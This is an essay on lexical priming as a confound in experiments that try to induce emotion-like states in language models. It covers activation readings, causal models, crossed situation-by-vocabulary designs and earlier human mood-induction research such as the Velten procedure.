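# Lexical Priming as a Confound in Emotion Induction Experiments on Language Models

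## How emotion is induced and measured in a language model

Emotion induction experiments try to put a language model into an emotion-like condition and measure the effects. Researchers give the model an emotional prompt, such as a message about a death in the family, and compare the results with those from a neutral prompt. The model's internal activity, the tone of its reply and its later decisions often shift together. One possible explanation is that a single emotion-like condition causes all these changes.

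Lexical priming is a rival explanation. It is the effect that particular words in a prompt have on later processing or output through learned association, whatever the text as a whole says. A message about a death tends to contain words like "grief" and "crying", and those words could affect each measurement separately. Lexical priming is therefore a confound, a factor that varies along with the one experimenters meant to vary, so the result could come from either.

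An induced state is a supposed single internal condition that the emotional prompt causes and that in turn drives several measurements. The term does not imply that the model feels anything. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) make the same caveat about their phrase "functional emotions" in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, an Anthropic study of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

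A user might write, "My mother died on Sunday. I am heartbroken and I can't stop crying. What should I do with her things?" The model replies with condolences and some advice. Later in the same conversation, the experimenter asks it to choose between a sure 50 dollars and a coin flip that pays 120 dollars or nothing. The comparison conversation opens with a question about clearing out a garage.

Emotion induction covers any prompt, event or intervention meant to put a model into an emotion-like state, such as the bereavement message. A cruder method puts a fixed emotional sentence before an ordinary question. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found that such prefixes usually changed average accuracy on standard tests only slightly, though the effects varied considerably by task, model and emotion. Other experimenters give the model a programming task that it cannot honestly solve and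 let it fail repeatedly.

### Reading a model's activations

A model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a list of numbers called the activation, which has 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The model computes this list in stages called layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's list, mixes in information from earlier tokens and passes on the revised list. According to *When Emotion Descriptors Fail*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, models have from dozens to more than a hundred layers, and the lists shift across them from a word's literal meaning towards its meaning in context.

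The choice of layer matters for priming. Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that early layers mostly represent the emotional tone of the nearest words regardless of context, while later layers represent the emotion relevant to the upcoming text. A measurement from an early layer just after "heartbroken" therefore mostly reflects the word itself.

Thousands of numbers per token are no use until someone boils them down, and the usual way to do so is an emotion direction. Researchers run the model on many texts of one emotion, say sadness, and on many other texts, and average the activations within each set. The direction v is the difference:

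v = (mean activation on sad texts) − (mean activation on other texts)

To score a new token with activation h, they take the dot product of h and v and divide it by the length of v. The result, h · v / |v|, is the activation reading. It is high when h extends far in the direction associated with the sad texts.

A direction built from two sets of text can also reflect differences between them other than emotion. Fan (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, built a gratitude direction for Llama from 506 short pieces that people had written for an earlier study. Some of the writers described a time they felt grateful, and the rest described their morning routine. The direction therefore mixes feeling with topic and with the wording of the instruction. Fan acknowledges this and accepted it on purpose, because the human experiment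 mixes them as well.

A probe does a similar job. It is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained on labelled examples to tell two kinds of activation apart. Fan's probe told the gratitude pieces from the morning-routine pieces with perfect accuracy on held-out examples, at every layer from the 10th to the 23rd. But a piece about a friend's kindness and a piece about making coffee differ in nearly every noun, so a classifier could separate them without detecting gratitude.

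Researchers often grade readings and probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two sad texts give readings of 0.9 and 0.4, and two neutral texts give 0.5 and 0.1. The sad text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. AUC measures how well the scores separate the two groups, but it doesn't identify which property of the texts caused the separation.

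Steering uses the same direction to change the model. The experimenter adds v, scaled to a chosen strength, to the activations while the model runs, and leaves the prompt unchanged. Fan skipped the writing task and added the gratitude direction at three middle layers. The model's ratings on the emotion questions rose with the strength of the steering. Steering too strongly degrades the output, and at the highest strength only 72 percent of the gratitude runs gave usable answers. Steering also counts as emotion induction because it is meant to put the model into an emotional state, even though it adds no emotional words to the prompt.

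### Three measurements of the bereavement prompt

The activation reading comes from the last token before the reply, which is the colon after "Assistant" in the format Anthropic's researchers use. By then the model has processed the whole message, and it uses the activation there to predict the reply's first token. In a test on eight prompts, Sofroniew and colleagues found that readings at the colon correlated at 0.87 with the average reading across the opening of the reply, against 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. This suggests that the colon is the better place to measure, but both sides of the correlation are activation readings, so it doesn't yet tie the activations to the words a user would see.

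The wording score is often computed with a lexicon that rates each word for valence (how pleasant it is), arousal (how stirring) and dominance (how much in control). *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) had a model complete word fragments, looked up each completed word in such a scheme and computed its distance from the centre of the target emotion's region. It also gave the model a list of emotional words, asked for ten of them back and averaged the valence of the ones returned, a test borrowed from human mood research. For the bereavement reply, the simplest wording score is the average valence of its words. This score will mark "I'm so sorry for your loss" as gloomy, even though the sentence is kind, because the lexicon scores words one at a time and some of these are unhappy.

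The safe-or-risky choice is the measurement furthest from the prompt, because a bet on a coin flip is unrelated to a funeral. The experimenter labels the options A and B and compares the model's probabilities for the two letters. This measures how strongly the model prefers one option, even when it would print the same letter every time. Sofroniew and colleagues recorded preferences this way for every pair of 64 activities in both orders, which made 4,032 pairings. In a human study of risk, *Do Emotional Carryover Effects Carry Over*, Masters et al. (2025) gave people different emotional tasks and then decisions involving risk and ambiguity. Their results cast doubt on some earlier claims that particular emotions change risk taking. So if the bereavement message shifts the model's choice, there is no agreed human result against which to check the direction of the shift.

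### Priming in people and in models

The concept of semantic priming, in which one word makes a related word easier to process, comes from experimental psychology. Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971), in *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, showed 12 high school students two strings of letters at once, one above the other, and asked them to press "yes" if both were real words. Some pairs were common associates, such as BREAD and BUTTER or NURSE and DOCTOR. The comparison pairs recombined the same words, as in BREAD and DOCTOR, so that only the pairing differed. The students took 855 milliseconds on average for associated pairs and 940 for the others, and 11 of the 12 showed a gap of more than 30 milliseconds. A second group, asked to judge whether the two strings were of the same kind (both words or both nonwords), showed a gap of 117 milliseconds.

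People respond faster to associated words such as BREAD and BUTTER when they appear together, even though the pair doesn't assert anything. Meyer and Schvaneveldt suggested that associated words might be stored close together in memory, and they pointed out that the effect need not involve retrieving a word's meaning. Priming complicates emotion research because a reaction to emotional words can look like a reaction to an emotional situation.

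A language model gives no button press to time, so researchers use probability in its place. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If a related word earlier in the text raises the probability of a target word, compared with an unrelated word in the same position, the model shows priming:

P(target | related word, context) > P(target | unrelated word, context)

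*Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming* (2020) applied this comparison to BERT, an earlier language model, and treated the difference as the counterpart of the difference in human response times. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reported a priming effect in GPT-3, using word pairs whose association psychologists had measured in people.

The effect is not always easy to detect. Colombi and Strapparava (2025), in *Semantic Priming in GPT*, gave GPT-4o mini sentences with a gap, each preceded by a related or an unrelated word. In one sentence, a Ferrari finished six places ... the Mercedes, with "above" as the target and either "below" or "postage" in front. They could recover the target's probability in both conditions for only 127 of 250 pairs, partly because the model breaks some words into several tokens. Among those 127, the related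 word significantly raised the target's probability. When they estimated the missing values and used the full set, the result was no longer significant (p = 0.088). A single word placed before a sentence evidently has a weak effect. The bereavement message contains several related words that would prime the model in the same direction, inside sentences it is supposed to answer, and we can't tell from single-pair experiments how large their combined effect is.

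Social scientists use "affective priming" to mean asking people to recall an event and write about it, in the hope of bringing back the emotion, and then measuring whether it affects later judgments. In the gratitude version that Fan replicated, participants describe either a specific time they felt sincerely grateful or their morning routine. Fan explicitly distinguishes this from priming in psychology, which uses briefly presented stimuli. "Emotion induction by recall" would be a clearer name.

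With a model, however, the recall method can introduce lexical priming. Fan's Llama model wrote its recollection and then answered the rating questions in one continuous output. Its emotion ratings were 1.10 points higher on a seven-point scale after the gratitude task than after the morning routine task, compared with a difference of 0.81 among the original human participants. An induced state could produce this difference, but so could the word "grateful", which appeared in the instruction and was still in the model's context when the ratings began.

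### Why agreement between measurements matters

Agreement between the measurements matters because many psychologists define emotion as several components changing together. Scherer (2005), in *What are emotions?*, describes an emotion as an episode of synchronised change across all or most of five components: appraisal of an event, bodily symptoms, readiness to act, expression in face and voice, and subjective feeling. He counts synchronisation among the most important features of emotion, and one that researchers can in principle measure. On a component theory like this, a raised heartbeat alone is not fear, since climbing stairs also raises it. In the bereavement measurements, the activation reading corresponds loosely to appraisal, the wording score to expression, and the safe-or-risky choice to readiness to act. When all three change together, the result resembles what one would expect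 of an emotion under Scherer's definition.

Even in people, researchers dispute whether such agreement points to a single cause. Mauss, Zerwas and colleagues (2024), in *Coherence of emotional response systems*, distinguish latent from emergent theories. According to latent theories, a charging bear causes fear, which then causes the pounding heart and the running. According to emergent theories, there is no such central mechanism. The responses arise separately, and people see an emotion when enough of them happen to fit the pattern. For language models, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) raise a further doubt in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*. The two psychologists, responding to the Anthropic work, think its emotion directions may represent emotion concepts, which anyone needs to understand the word "grief", rather than the states those concepts refer to.

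Suppose that after the bereavement message the sadness reading rises, the reply becomes sombre, and the model favours the sure 50 dollars more than it did after the question about the garage. One induced state may have caused all three changes, or the words "heartbroken" and "crying" may have caused each change separately, without a shared underlying state.

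## How emotional words alone could make the measurements agree

Both explanations are causal models, meaning statements of what affects what. We call them the shared-state model and the separate-paths model.

Separate paths: wording → reading, wording → tone, wording → choice

Shared state: wording → state → reading, tone and choice

Under both models, the measurements agree because they have a common cause, a factor that influences two or more variables and so makes them correlate even though they don't affect each other. That factor is the wording itself in the separate-paths model and the shared state in the shared-state model.

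### The same correlation from two models

Suppose an experimenter runs many different prompts, half with emotional wording and half with neutral wording. L is +1 for emotional wording and −1 for neutral wording, so it has mean 0 and variance 1. Higher numbers on the three measurements mean a sadder reading, a gloomier reply and a stronger preference for the sure 50 dollars.

In the separate-paths model, each measurement M is

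M = 0.8L + noise, where the noise has variance 0.36 and is independent for each measurement.

The variance of M is 0.8² × 1 + 0.36 = 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Two measurements have only L in common, so their covariance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.64. Because both variances are 1, the correlation is also 0.64.

In the shared-state model, the wording sets the state S, and the state sets each measurement:

S = 0.8L + noise of variance 0.36

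M = 0.8S + independent noise of variance 0.36

S and M each have variance 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Two measurements share S, so their covariance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.64, and their correlation is again 0.64. An experimenter who pools the emotional and neutral prompts therefore gets the same correlation under both models, and a larger sample makes the estimate more precise without helping to tell the models apart.

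The models give different correlations when the wording doesn't vary. Among the emotional prompts alone, L is always +1. In the separate-paths model, 0.8L is then always 0.8, so the measurements vary only because of independent noise, and the correlation between any two is 0. In the shared-state model, S still varies because of its own noise, with variance 0.36. The covariance of two measurements is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.2304, the variance of each is 0.2304 + 0.36 = 0.5904, and the correlation is 0.2304 / 0.5904, or about 0.39.

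So a correlation that persists among prompts with the same wording is evidence for a shared state, while its absence is weaker evidence against one. The example assumes that the state moves all three measurements equally, which a real state might not do. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), for instance, classifiers could detect an artificially added pain state in the models' activations, but the models did not report it.

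### Why wording is hard to hold fixed

Two people who read the same message bring different memories and moods to it, which causes much of the noise in experiments on people. A language model's forward pass, the computation that turns a prompt into activations and next-token probabilities, has no such source of variation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that the forward pass returns exactly the same result for the same set of requests. Answers vary mainly because the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. On hosted services, small numerical differences also arise because the number of requests the server processes together keeps changing.

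Apart from those small differences, two prompts give different sadness readings only because their texts differ. The noise term for the activation reading in the worked example therefore represents the effect of text features that nobody coded, such as topic or length. Those features may well affect the tone of the reply too. If they do, the noise terms aren't independent, and even the separate-paths model gives a correlation above 0 at fixed wording.

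Because a prompt's activation is deterministic, sampling more replies doesn't produce more prompt readings. If the experimenter samples 100 replies to the bereavement message, all 100 share one prompt activation, so the prompt reading can't correlate with differences among them. Ten prompts with 100 replies each supply only ten prompt readings. Readings from tokens inside the reply do vary between samples, but they vary with the sampled words. A reply that opens with "I'm so sorry" raises later readings through its own vocabulary, and if the coin-flip question comes next in the same conversation, that vocabulary can also prime the choice. Asking the question in a separate copy of the conversation, cut off before the reply, prevents the reply from priming the choice.

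An identical prompt gives an identical reading, so the experimenter has to keep the vocabulary fixed while changing something else in the text. Letting everything vary and adjusting statistically for each prompt's score on an emotion lexicon is easier, but it leaves residual confounding, the part of a confound's influence that remains because the adjustment relies on an imperfect measure.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrated this with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, both driven by hot weather. Over 120 simulated days, the two correlated at 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot the day felt, a noisy stand-in for temperature, reduced it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repeats of the simulation, a spurious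 link remained after adjusting for the ratings 92 percent of the time.

The same thing happens in the bereavement example. Suppose the lexicon score correlates at 0.8 with the true emotional wording and its errors are random. In the separate-paths model each measurement correlates with the wording at 0.8, so it correlates with the lexicon score at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The correlation between two measurements after adjustment for the score is then

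(0.64 − 0.64 × 0.64) / (1 − 0.64 × 0.64) = 0.2304 / 0.5904 ≈ 0.39

The shared-state model gives a correlation of 0.39 when the wording really is fixed, so an experimenter who controls for wording with a fairly good lexicon could find the same value and report a shared state in a system that has none. The lexicon score would have to correlate with the true wording at about 0.97 before the remaining correlation fell to 0.1.

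More data makes the mistake more likely. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a standard significance test would wrongly show that a variable has its own effect when a confound fully explains the association. With 30,000 observations, modest correlations of 0.2 and a reliability of 0.4, the error rate was 76 percent instead of the nominal 5 percent. A large sample makes the test sensitive enough to detect the part of the confound that the noisy adjustment failed to remove. People who experiment on language models are especially vulnerable to this error because they can generate thousands of prompts in an afternoon.

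Adjusting for one imperfect stand-in for a confounder generally reduces the bias without removing it, while several stand-ins can sometimes remove it, according to *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (2016). *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference* (2012) gives a method for recovering the unbiased effect when the analyst knows the stand-in's error rate for each true value of the confounder. That condition is hard to meet for emotional wording, because there is no true score to check the lexicon against. *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) shows that the leftover bias depends partly on how closely the stand-in tracks the treatment, and can grow as the two become more closely linked. This is a concern for natural messages, where sad events and sad words nearly always occur together.

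### A changed text changes several things at once

Social scientists faced this problem before anyone tried to induce sadness in a language model. Suppose a researcher asks people to rate short biographies of candidates to learn whether voters favour those who have served in the military. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) points out that the researcher can randomise only whole biographies, not the mention of military service within them.

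In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer study latent treatments, which are features that an experimenter can change only by changing the text, such as an attack on an opponent. Unmeasured features may change at the same time. Randomly assigning texts to readers makes the groups of readers comparable but doesn't make the texts comparable. They show that a simple comparison of averages is safe if the unmeasured features are unrelated to the treatment, or if they don't affect the outcome.

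Fong and Grimmer invent an example about negative campaign advertisements and voter turnout. Suppose turnout also depends on whether an advertisement discusses policy, and negative advertisements discuss policy at a different rate from other advertisements. In their example, negativity itself lowers turnout by 8 percentage points, but turnout differs by 10.7 points between the two groups of viewers, even though the researchers assigned the advertisements at random. In the bereavement experiment, the emotional situation corresponds to negativity, and the words "heartbroken" and "crying" correspond to the discussion of policy.

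Fong and Grimmer also examined 51 articles from two leading political science journals. Of the 29 survey experiments among them, 66 percent were open to this kind of confounding and 97 percent used a single text for each condition. They recommend writing many texts per condition, so that the experimenter can measure and adjust for a feature that later turns out to matter. In their own experiment on American support for protesters in Hong Kong, the texts that mentioned a US commitment also tended to mention dates from the 1980s and 1990s. Because the wording varied widely within each condition, they could adjust for the dates afterwards, which lowered the estimated effect of the commitment from 5.2 to 4.7 points on a 100-point scale.

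A second application used a sentiment dictionary, the same kind of tool that experimenters use on language models' output. Democrats rated Donald Trump's tweets attacking the media or Hillary Clinton about 45 points lower than his other tweets, on a scale from −200 to 200. Adjusting for whether the tweet's words were positive reduced the gap to 34 points. A dictionary measures sentiment imperfectly, so some of the remaining gap may still come from sentiment.

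Researchers can adjust for too much. Fong and Grimmer advise against adjusting for any consequence of the treatment, and they give tone as the example, because a harsh tone is part of what makes an advertisement negative. Someone whose mother has died will ordinarily use sad words, and those words are part of the information the model receives about the death. An analysis that removes all sad vocabulary may therefore remove some of the induction too. This is a good reason to prefer designs that vary vocabulary and situation separately from the start.

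Readers also infer things that the text leaves out. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) call two versions of a scenario information equivalent if readers of both form the same background beliefs and differ only in the belief being studied. Otherwise, differences in background beliefs may cause the effect. They told 3,080 Americans about a country developing nuclear weapons and randomly described it as a democracy or not. People told that it was a democracy also guessed that it was richer, more Christian and more likely to be a US ally. In the basic version, all ten background beliefs measured differed between the groups. Asking people to treat the country as abstract did not help. Stating some background facts made the groups' beliefs more similar only for those facts and closely related ones. The most effective version had chance decide whether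 the country stayed a democracy. In that version, a gunman shot the president of a fragile democracy, and democracy lasted only if the president survived.

The bereavement message has the same weakness. A model that learns of a death may infer that the user faces funeral costs, and may favour the sure 50 dollars for that reason, without any emotion-like state. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found a similar problem when they used language models as simulated customers. Changing the treatment in the prompt systematically shifted other variables that the prompt did not specify. Specifying those variables makes them artificially prominent in the simulated decision. Gui and Toubia propose telling the model how the experiment works, but this works poorly for emotion induction because a description of the design would itself put emotional words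 into the prompt.

Dafoe and colleagues are concerned with what readers conclude from a text. Fong and Grimmer describe a problem in the text itself, which exists even if readers infer nothing. Lexical priming is a problem of the second kind, because the words can affect the model whether or not it draws any conclusion from them.

### Crossing the situation with the vocabulary

A more direct approach is to write prompts in which emotional situations and emotional words occur in every combination. The table does this for the bereavement message. Its last two columns give the average measurement each explanation predicts, using the strengths from the worked example. The separate-paths column assumes that only the vocabulary affects the measurements, while the shared-state column assumes that they reflect a state that depends only on the situation.

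| Situation | Vocabulary | Prompt | Separate paths from words | One state that follows the situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bereavement | Emotional | "My mother died on Sunday. I am heartbroken and I can't stop crying. What should I do with her things?" | +0.80 | +0.64 |
| Bereavement | Plain | "The hospital rang on Sunday. On Monday I chose the hymns and handed over Mum's blue dress. What should I do with her things?" | −0.80 | +0.64 |
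| Broken record player | Emotional | "My mother's record player died on Sunday. Heartbroken and Can't Stop Crying are on the floor, out of their sleeves. What should I do with her things?" | +0.80 | −0.64 |
| Broken record player | Plain | "My mother's record player stopped on Sunday. Two albums are on the floor, out of their sleeves. What should I do with her things?" | −0.80 | −0.64 |

An experiment that compares a heartbroken message with a bland one uses only the top and bottom rows, where both explanations predict a fall. The explanations predict opposite signs in the middle rows, so those rows can distinguish them. Real results would probably fall somewhere between the two predictions, and the design can estimate how much vocabulary and situation each contribute. The vocabulary effect is the average difference between emotional and plain wording across the two situations, and the situation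 effect is the average difference between bereavement and the broken record player across the two vocabularies.

These averages show what the measurements respond to, but not whether a single state lies behind them, because one state that reacts to vocabulary would produce the same averages as separate paths from vocabulary to each measurement. Comparing the three measurements provides a further check. Suppose the situation moves the sadness reading by 0.8 and the vocabulary moves it by 0.2, a ratio of four to one. If one state carries both effects, and each measurement rises in proportion to that state, then the tone and the choice must show the same ratio, even if they move less. A choice that shifts by 0.4 with the situation and 0.1 with the vocabulary fits this pattern. If those two shifts were reversed, one such state could not account for both the sadness reading and the choice.

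*A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation* (2020) develops formal tests of the claim that one underlying factor produces several measurements. One test needs at least three measurements, the number in the bereavement experiment. These tests can reject the claim but not confirm it, because a single state would produce equal ratios, but separate paths could happen to produce them too.

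Prompts that separate emotional words from emotional situations are difficult to write. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) contains 80 emotional texts rich in emotion words, 96 emotional vignettes without them and 96 neutral texts on the same topics as the vignettes. These cover every combination except emotional words in an unemotional situation. That combination requires tricks like the record titles, and a model may find such a prompt strange and respond to the strangeness. The plain bereavement prompt contains no emotion words, but "hospital" and "hymns" often appear with grief in ordinary writing. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, makes this objection to experiments that forbid only the emotion word, since the vocabulary that goes with it remains.

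### What each control blocks

No single control rules out every way the emotional words could affect the measurements. The table lists the main controls. A matched neutral text is similar to the emotional text in topic, length and style but lacks the emotional content. A minimal pair is two prompts that differ only in one word, number or arrangement that changes the meaning. A static word embedding is one fixed vector per word, learned from which words occur near it, and it stays the same whatever sentence the word appears in.

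| Control | Path it blocks | Path it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting for a lexicon score | Part of the effect of words that the lexicon rates | Errors in the score, unrated words, words whose meaning depends on context |
| Scenario without emotion words | Priming by words such as "grief" and "crying" | Priming by words that go with them, such as "hymns" |
| Matched neutral text | Differences in topic, length and style | The words that make the emotional version emotional |
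| Emotion words in an unemotional situation | The emotional situation, so that any remaining shift points to the words | Reactions to an odd prompt |
| Minimal pair | Nearly all differences in vocabulary | Associations of the one changed item, and inferences from it |
| Many texts per condition | Quirks of a single text | Anything common to all the texts in a condition |
| Chance decides the outcome within the story | Many background inferences about the user | Words that describe the outcome |
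| Separate copy of the conversation for each measurement | Priming of a later measurement by the model's own reply | Priming by the prompt |
| Comparison with static word embeddings | Credit for results that fixed word associations can reproduce | Associations that depend on context |
| Steering instead of an emotional prompt | Emotional words in the prompt | Vocabulary built into the direction, and emotional words in the output |

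Some of these controls work well together. A minimal pair keeps the vocabulary almost constant, but a single contrast might be a quirk, and using many different minimal pairs reduces that risk. Adding a lexicon score to a design that already varies vocabulary and situation separately is much safer than relying on the score alone, because the score then has less to correct. Using more scenarios doesn't remove a confound they all share. If twenty scenarios avoid emotion words but all mention hospitals, priming by the word "hospital" could explain the results just as well as if there were only one scenario.

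### The objection that a state would be made of associations

The contrast between learned association and an emotion-like state may look false. A language model learns from patterns in text, so any emotion-like state inside it would itself consist of learned associations. On this view, explaining the measurements by association doesn't rule out such a state, just as explaining human grief by neurons doesn't rule out grief.

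Barenholtz argues that word associations account for much of what researchers decode from language models. He allows that the models' advantage over static embeddings could come from a more sophisticated encoding of the same kind of association or from something different in kind, and he does not claim that his comparisons fully separate the two. Showing that a model relies only on association would be a poor argument against its having an emotional state, because the same argument would apply to its grasp of grammar.

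But lexical priming is more than association, because the particular words have their effect regardless of what the text as a whole says. "My mother died on Sunday" and "My mother's record player died on Sunday" share most of their words. A model that reacts to "died" near "mother" treats them alike, whereas one that interprets the whole sentence does not. Both models rely on learned associations, but the crossed design can still distinguish them.

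A second remaining difference is whether a single variable inside the model drives the reading, the tone and the coin-flip choice. If one does, changing only that variable should shift all three together, whatever it is made of. If there are only separate paths, changing whatever raises the reading should leave the choice unchanged.

Whether the measurements share a cause is a separate question from whether the model responded to the event described, so an induced state and lexical priming are not mutually exclusive. A model might have one general state of gloom that a record called *Can't Stop Crying* triggers as readily as a death does. That would be an induced state triggered by vocabulary. It would support the claim that the measurements share a cause, but not the claim that the model had responded to a bereavement.

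The measurements can also agree with neither priming nor a shared emotional state, because each response follows separately from the meaning of the message. This case is easier to overlook. A model might understand that the user's mother has died, write gently because gentle replies suit bereaved people, and prefer the sure 50 dollars because funerals are expensive. The crossed design would show a clean effect of the situation on all three measurements, and a researcher who had ruled out vocabulary could easily mistake that effect for an emotion. Ruling out this explanation requires evidence that the measurements still vary together when the situation and the wording both stay the same, or an experiment that changes the supposed state directly.

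## Human mood experiments that faced the same problem

Psychologists faced this confound in human experiments decades before anyone gave an emotional prompt to a language model. A standard way to make volunteers sad was to have them read sad sentences. By the early 1980s, critics were asking whether the sentences changed people's moods or only brought sad words and ideas to mind.

### The Velten procedure

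The sentences came from *A laboratory task for induction of mood states* (Velten, 1968). In the Velten procedure, people read a series of statements about themselves and try to feel the mood the statements suggest. The statements start close to neutral and grow steadily sadder or happier, depending on the group. A comparison group reads only neutral statements. The procedure is easy to standardise and can work with as few as 12 statements. It became one of the most common ways of changing mood in the laboratory.

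Some critics complained about demand characteristics, the cues that let participants work out what the experimenter wants. Someone who reads a run of gloomy statements and then gets a mood questionnaire can easily guess which answers the experimenter expects. Others complained about priming. The statements are full of sad words, which could bring sad concepts to mind more readily, including the ones on the questionnaire, even if the reader's mood hasn't changed.

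Finegan and Seligman, in *In defense of the Velten mood introduction procedure*, used a placebo to test whether participants simply report the mood the experimenter seems to want. They gave people the neutral statements but told them to feel either a positive or a negative mood. If demand explained the results, the two groups should have reported different moods. They didn't differ from each other or from people who read the neutral statements in the ordinary way. Only the real sad and happy statements produced differences in depression, anxiety and hostility.

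This is a good answer to the complaint about demand, although other tests of that complaint gave mixed results. It doesn't answer the complaint about priming, because the groups whose scores differed were also the only groups that had read emotional statements. The placebo changed what people thought they should feel but not the words they read, so it couldn't test for priming, which requires varying the words while keeping the mood the same.

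*Content Dimensions of the Velten Mood Induction Procedure*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Illinois, compared how much the negative content of the procedure's statements and their reference to the reader each contribute to a bad mood. This comparison is useful because "I have failed again" and "he has failed again" contain almost the same words, so a difference between their effects would be hard to attribute to the words. An experimenter could make a similar comparison with a language model by having the user report either their own mother's death or a stranger's.

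### Sad moods and sad memories

The priming complaint was a particular problem for research on memory. Happy people tend to remember happy material better than sad material, while sad people tend to show the reverse or remember both equally. This is called mood-congruent memory. The psychologist Gordon Bower explained it in 1981 with a network model, in which a mood activates the words and memories linked to it. In this model, the sad statements cause a sad mood, which makes sad memories easier to retrieve.

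In the cognitive-priming account, associated with psychologist John Riskind, the statements affect memory more directly. Sad statements bring sad thoughts to mind, and those thoughts make sad memories easier to retrieve, whatever happens to the person's mood. Rholes, Riskind and Lane, in *Emotional States and Memory Biases* (1987), treated cognitive priming and mood as two separate influences on memory. In its strongest form, the account is the separate-paths model with a memory test in place of the coin flip. It predicts that sad words will bias memory even in people who don't feel sad, and that two methods of making people equally sad will bias memory differently if they bring different thoughts to mind.

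Studying moods that nobody induced avoids priming participants with the experimenter's words. *Mood-congruent judgment over time* (1995) argues that influences other than mood could explain the evidence from both clinical patients and induced moods. It then reports mood-congruent memory in three studies of 614 ordinary people in everyday moods. That is reassuring, but someone in a bad mood often has a reason for it, such as an argument that morning, and thinking about the argument in their own words could prime sad memories much as a Velten statement does.

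A stricter test gives people the mood and the words separately. Centerbar, Schnall and colleagues did this in the third of five experiments in *Affective Incoherence* (2008). They played 58 students either cheerful Mozart or slow, mournful pieces by Barber and Mahler for twelve and a half minutes, without mentioning emotion. The students then did a scrambled sentence task, underlining the three words out of four that made a sentence. Half of the items were neutral. The rest were happy for half of the students and sad for the others, such as "depressed seemed they you", so each kind of music occurred with each kind of word.

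Next, the students read a story in which a man called Paul recalls ten happy and ten sad events from his past. They drew a map of the United States, answered some questions about Paul and then wrote down as many of the events as they could remember. Those who had unscrambled happy sentences recalled more of the happy events, and those who had unscrambled sad sentences recalled more of the sad ones (p = 0.04). The words therefore produced the pattern that the network model attributes to mood, but the music used to induce mood did not.

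There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. Centerbar and colleagues hadn't predicted it, and in the experiments before and after this one the same pattern was either absent or too weak to be significant. The comparison was also biased towards the words, because the music came first and many students were no longer in the mood by the end of the session. A mood that had faded by the time of the memory test could hardly have affected it. The experiment shows that emotional words can bias memory without a matching mood, but it is poor evidence that moods have no effect of their own.

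Centerbar and colleagues focused on whether the words matched the mood. Students whose music matched their sentences recalled an average of 1.36 more events than students whose music and sentences clashed, although this difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). Neither the music nor the sentences alone changed the total recalled. Experiments that crossed the sentences with arm movements showed the same pattern. In people, then, the effects of words and mood don't simply add up, and an experiment that varied only one of them would have missed the effect of matching them.

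### Activating a concept without the feeling

Innes-Ker and Niedenthal studied the distinction directly in *Emotion Concepts and Emotional States in Social Judgment and Categorization* (2002). To bring the concept of happiness or sadness to mind without making anyone happier or sadder, they also used scrambled sentences. Abbassi, Blanchette and colleagues describe the design in their 2015 review of research on emotional words, *Emotional words can be embodied or disembodied*.

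The materials included 30 four-word sentences about behaviour, situations and reactions that go with happy or sad feelings, such as "the guest felt satisfied". The experimenters added a fifth word with the same emotional tone, in this case "ease", and shuffled all five. Participants built a four-word sentence from each set. Each list also contained 15 neutral sentences, which made the emotional theme less one-sided. Afterwards, participants rated their own emotional state and did a lexical decision task, in which they judged as fast as they could whether a string of letters was a word.

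Unscrambling emotional sentences didn't change how people said they felt, but it did make them faster at recognising words that fitted the concept they had been working with. "Joke" sped up responses to "sunbeam" but not to "speech", and "tears" sped up responses to "disease" but not to "breath". None of these target words names an emotion, so the effect had spread beyond emotion words to words with a similar tone.

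*Emotion Congruence in Perception* reports two experiments in which researchers made participants feel happy or sad and then gave them a lexical decision task. Participants recognised words more easily when the words were specifically related to their emotional state. An induced emotion can therefore speed up the recognition of emotional words, and so can a concept activated without any reported emotion. Someone who recognises "sunbeam" quickly may be happy, or may only have been building sentences about satisfied guests. A higher sadness reading in a language model after the bereavement message is ambiguous in the same way.

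The separation depends on people reporting their feelings accurately, and some evidence suggests they don't always do so. Abbassi and colleagues note that unscrambling emotional sentences can cause small changes in the face and body even when people report no emotion. In the first experiment of *Affective Incoherence*, students who had unscrambled happy sentences rated themselves slightly more cheerful than those who had unscrambled sad ones (5.90 against 5.43 on a nine-point scale). *Emotion Simulation During Language Comprehension* (Havas, Glenberg and Rinck, 2007) cites Innes-Ker and Niedenthal for "limited interactions" between mood and lexical decisions. So the scrambled sentence task is a good way to activate concepts with little emotion, but it doesn't guarantee none.

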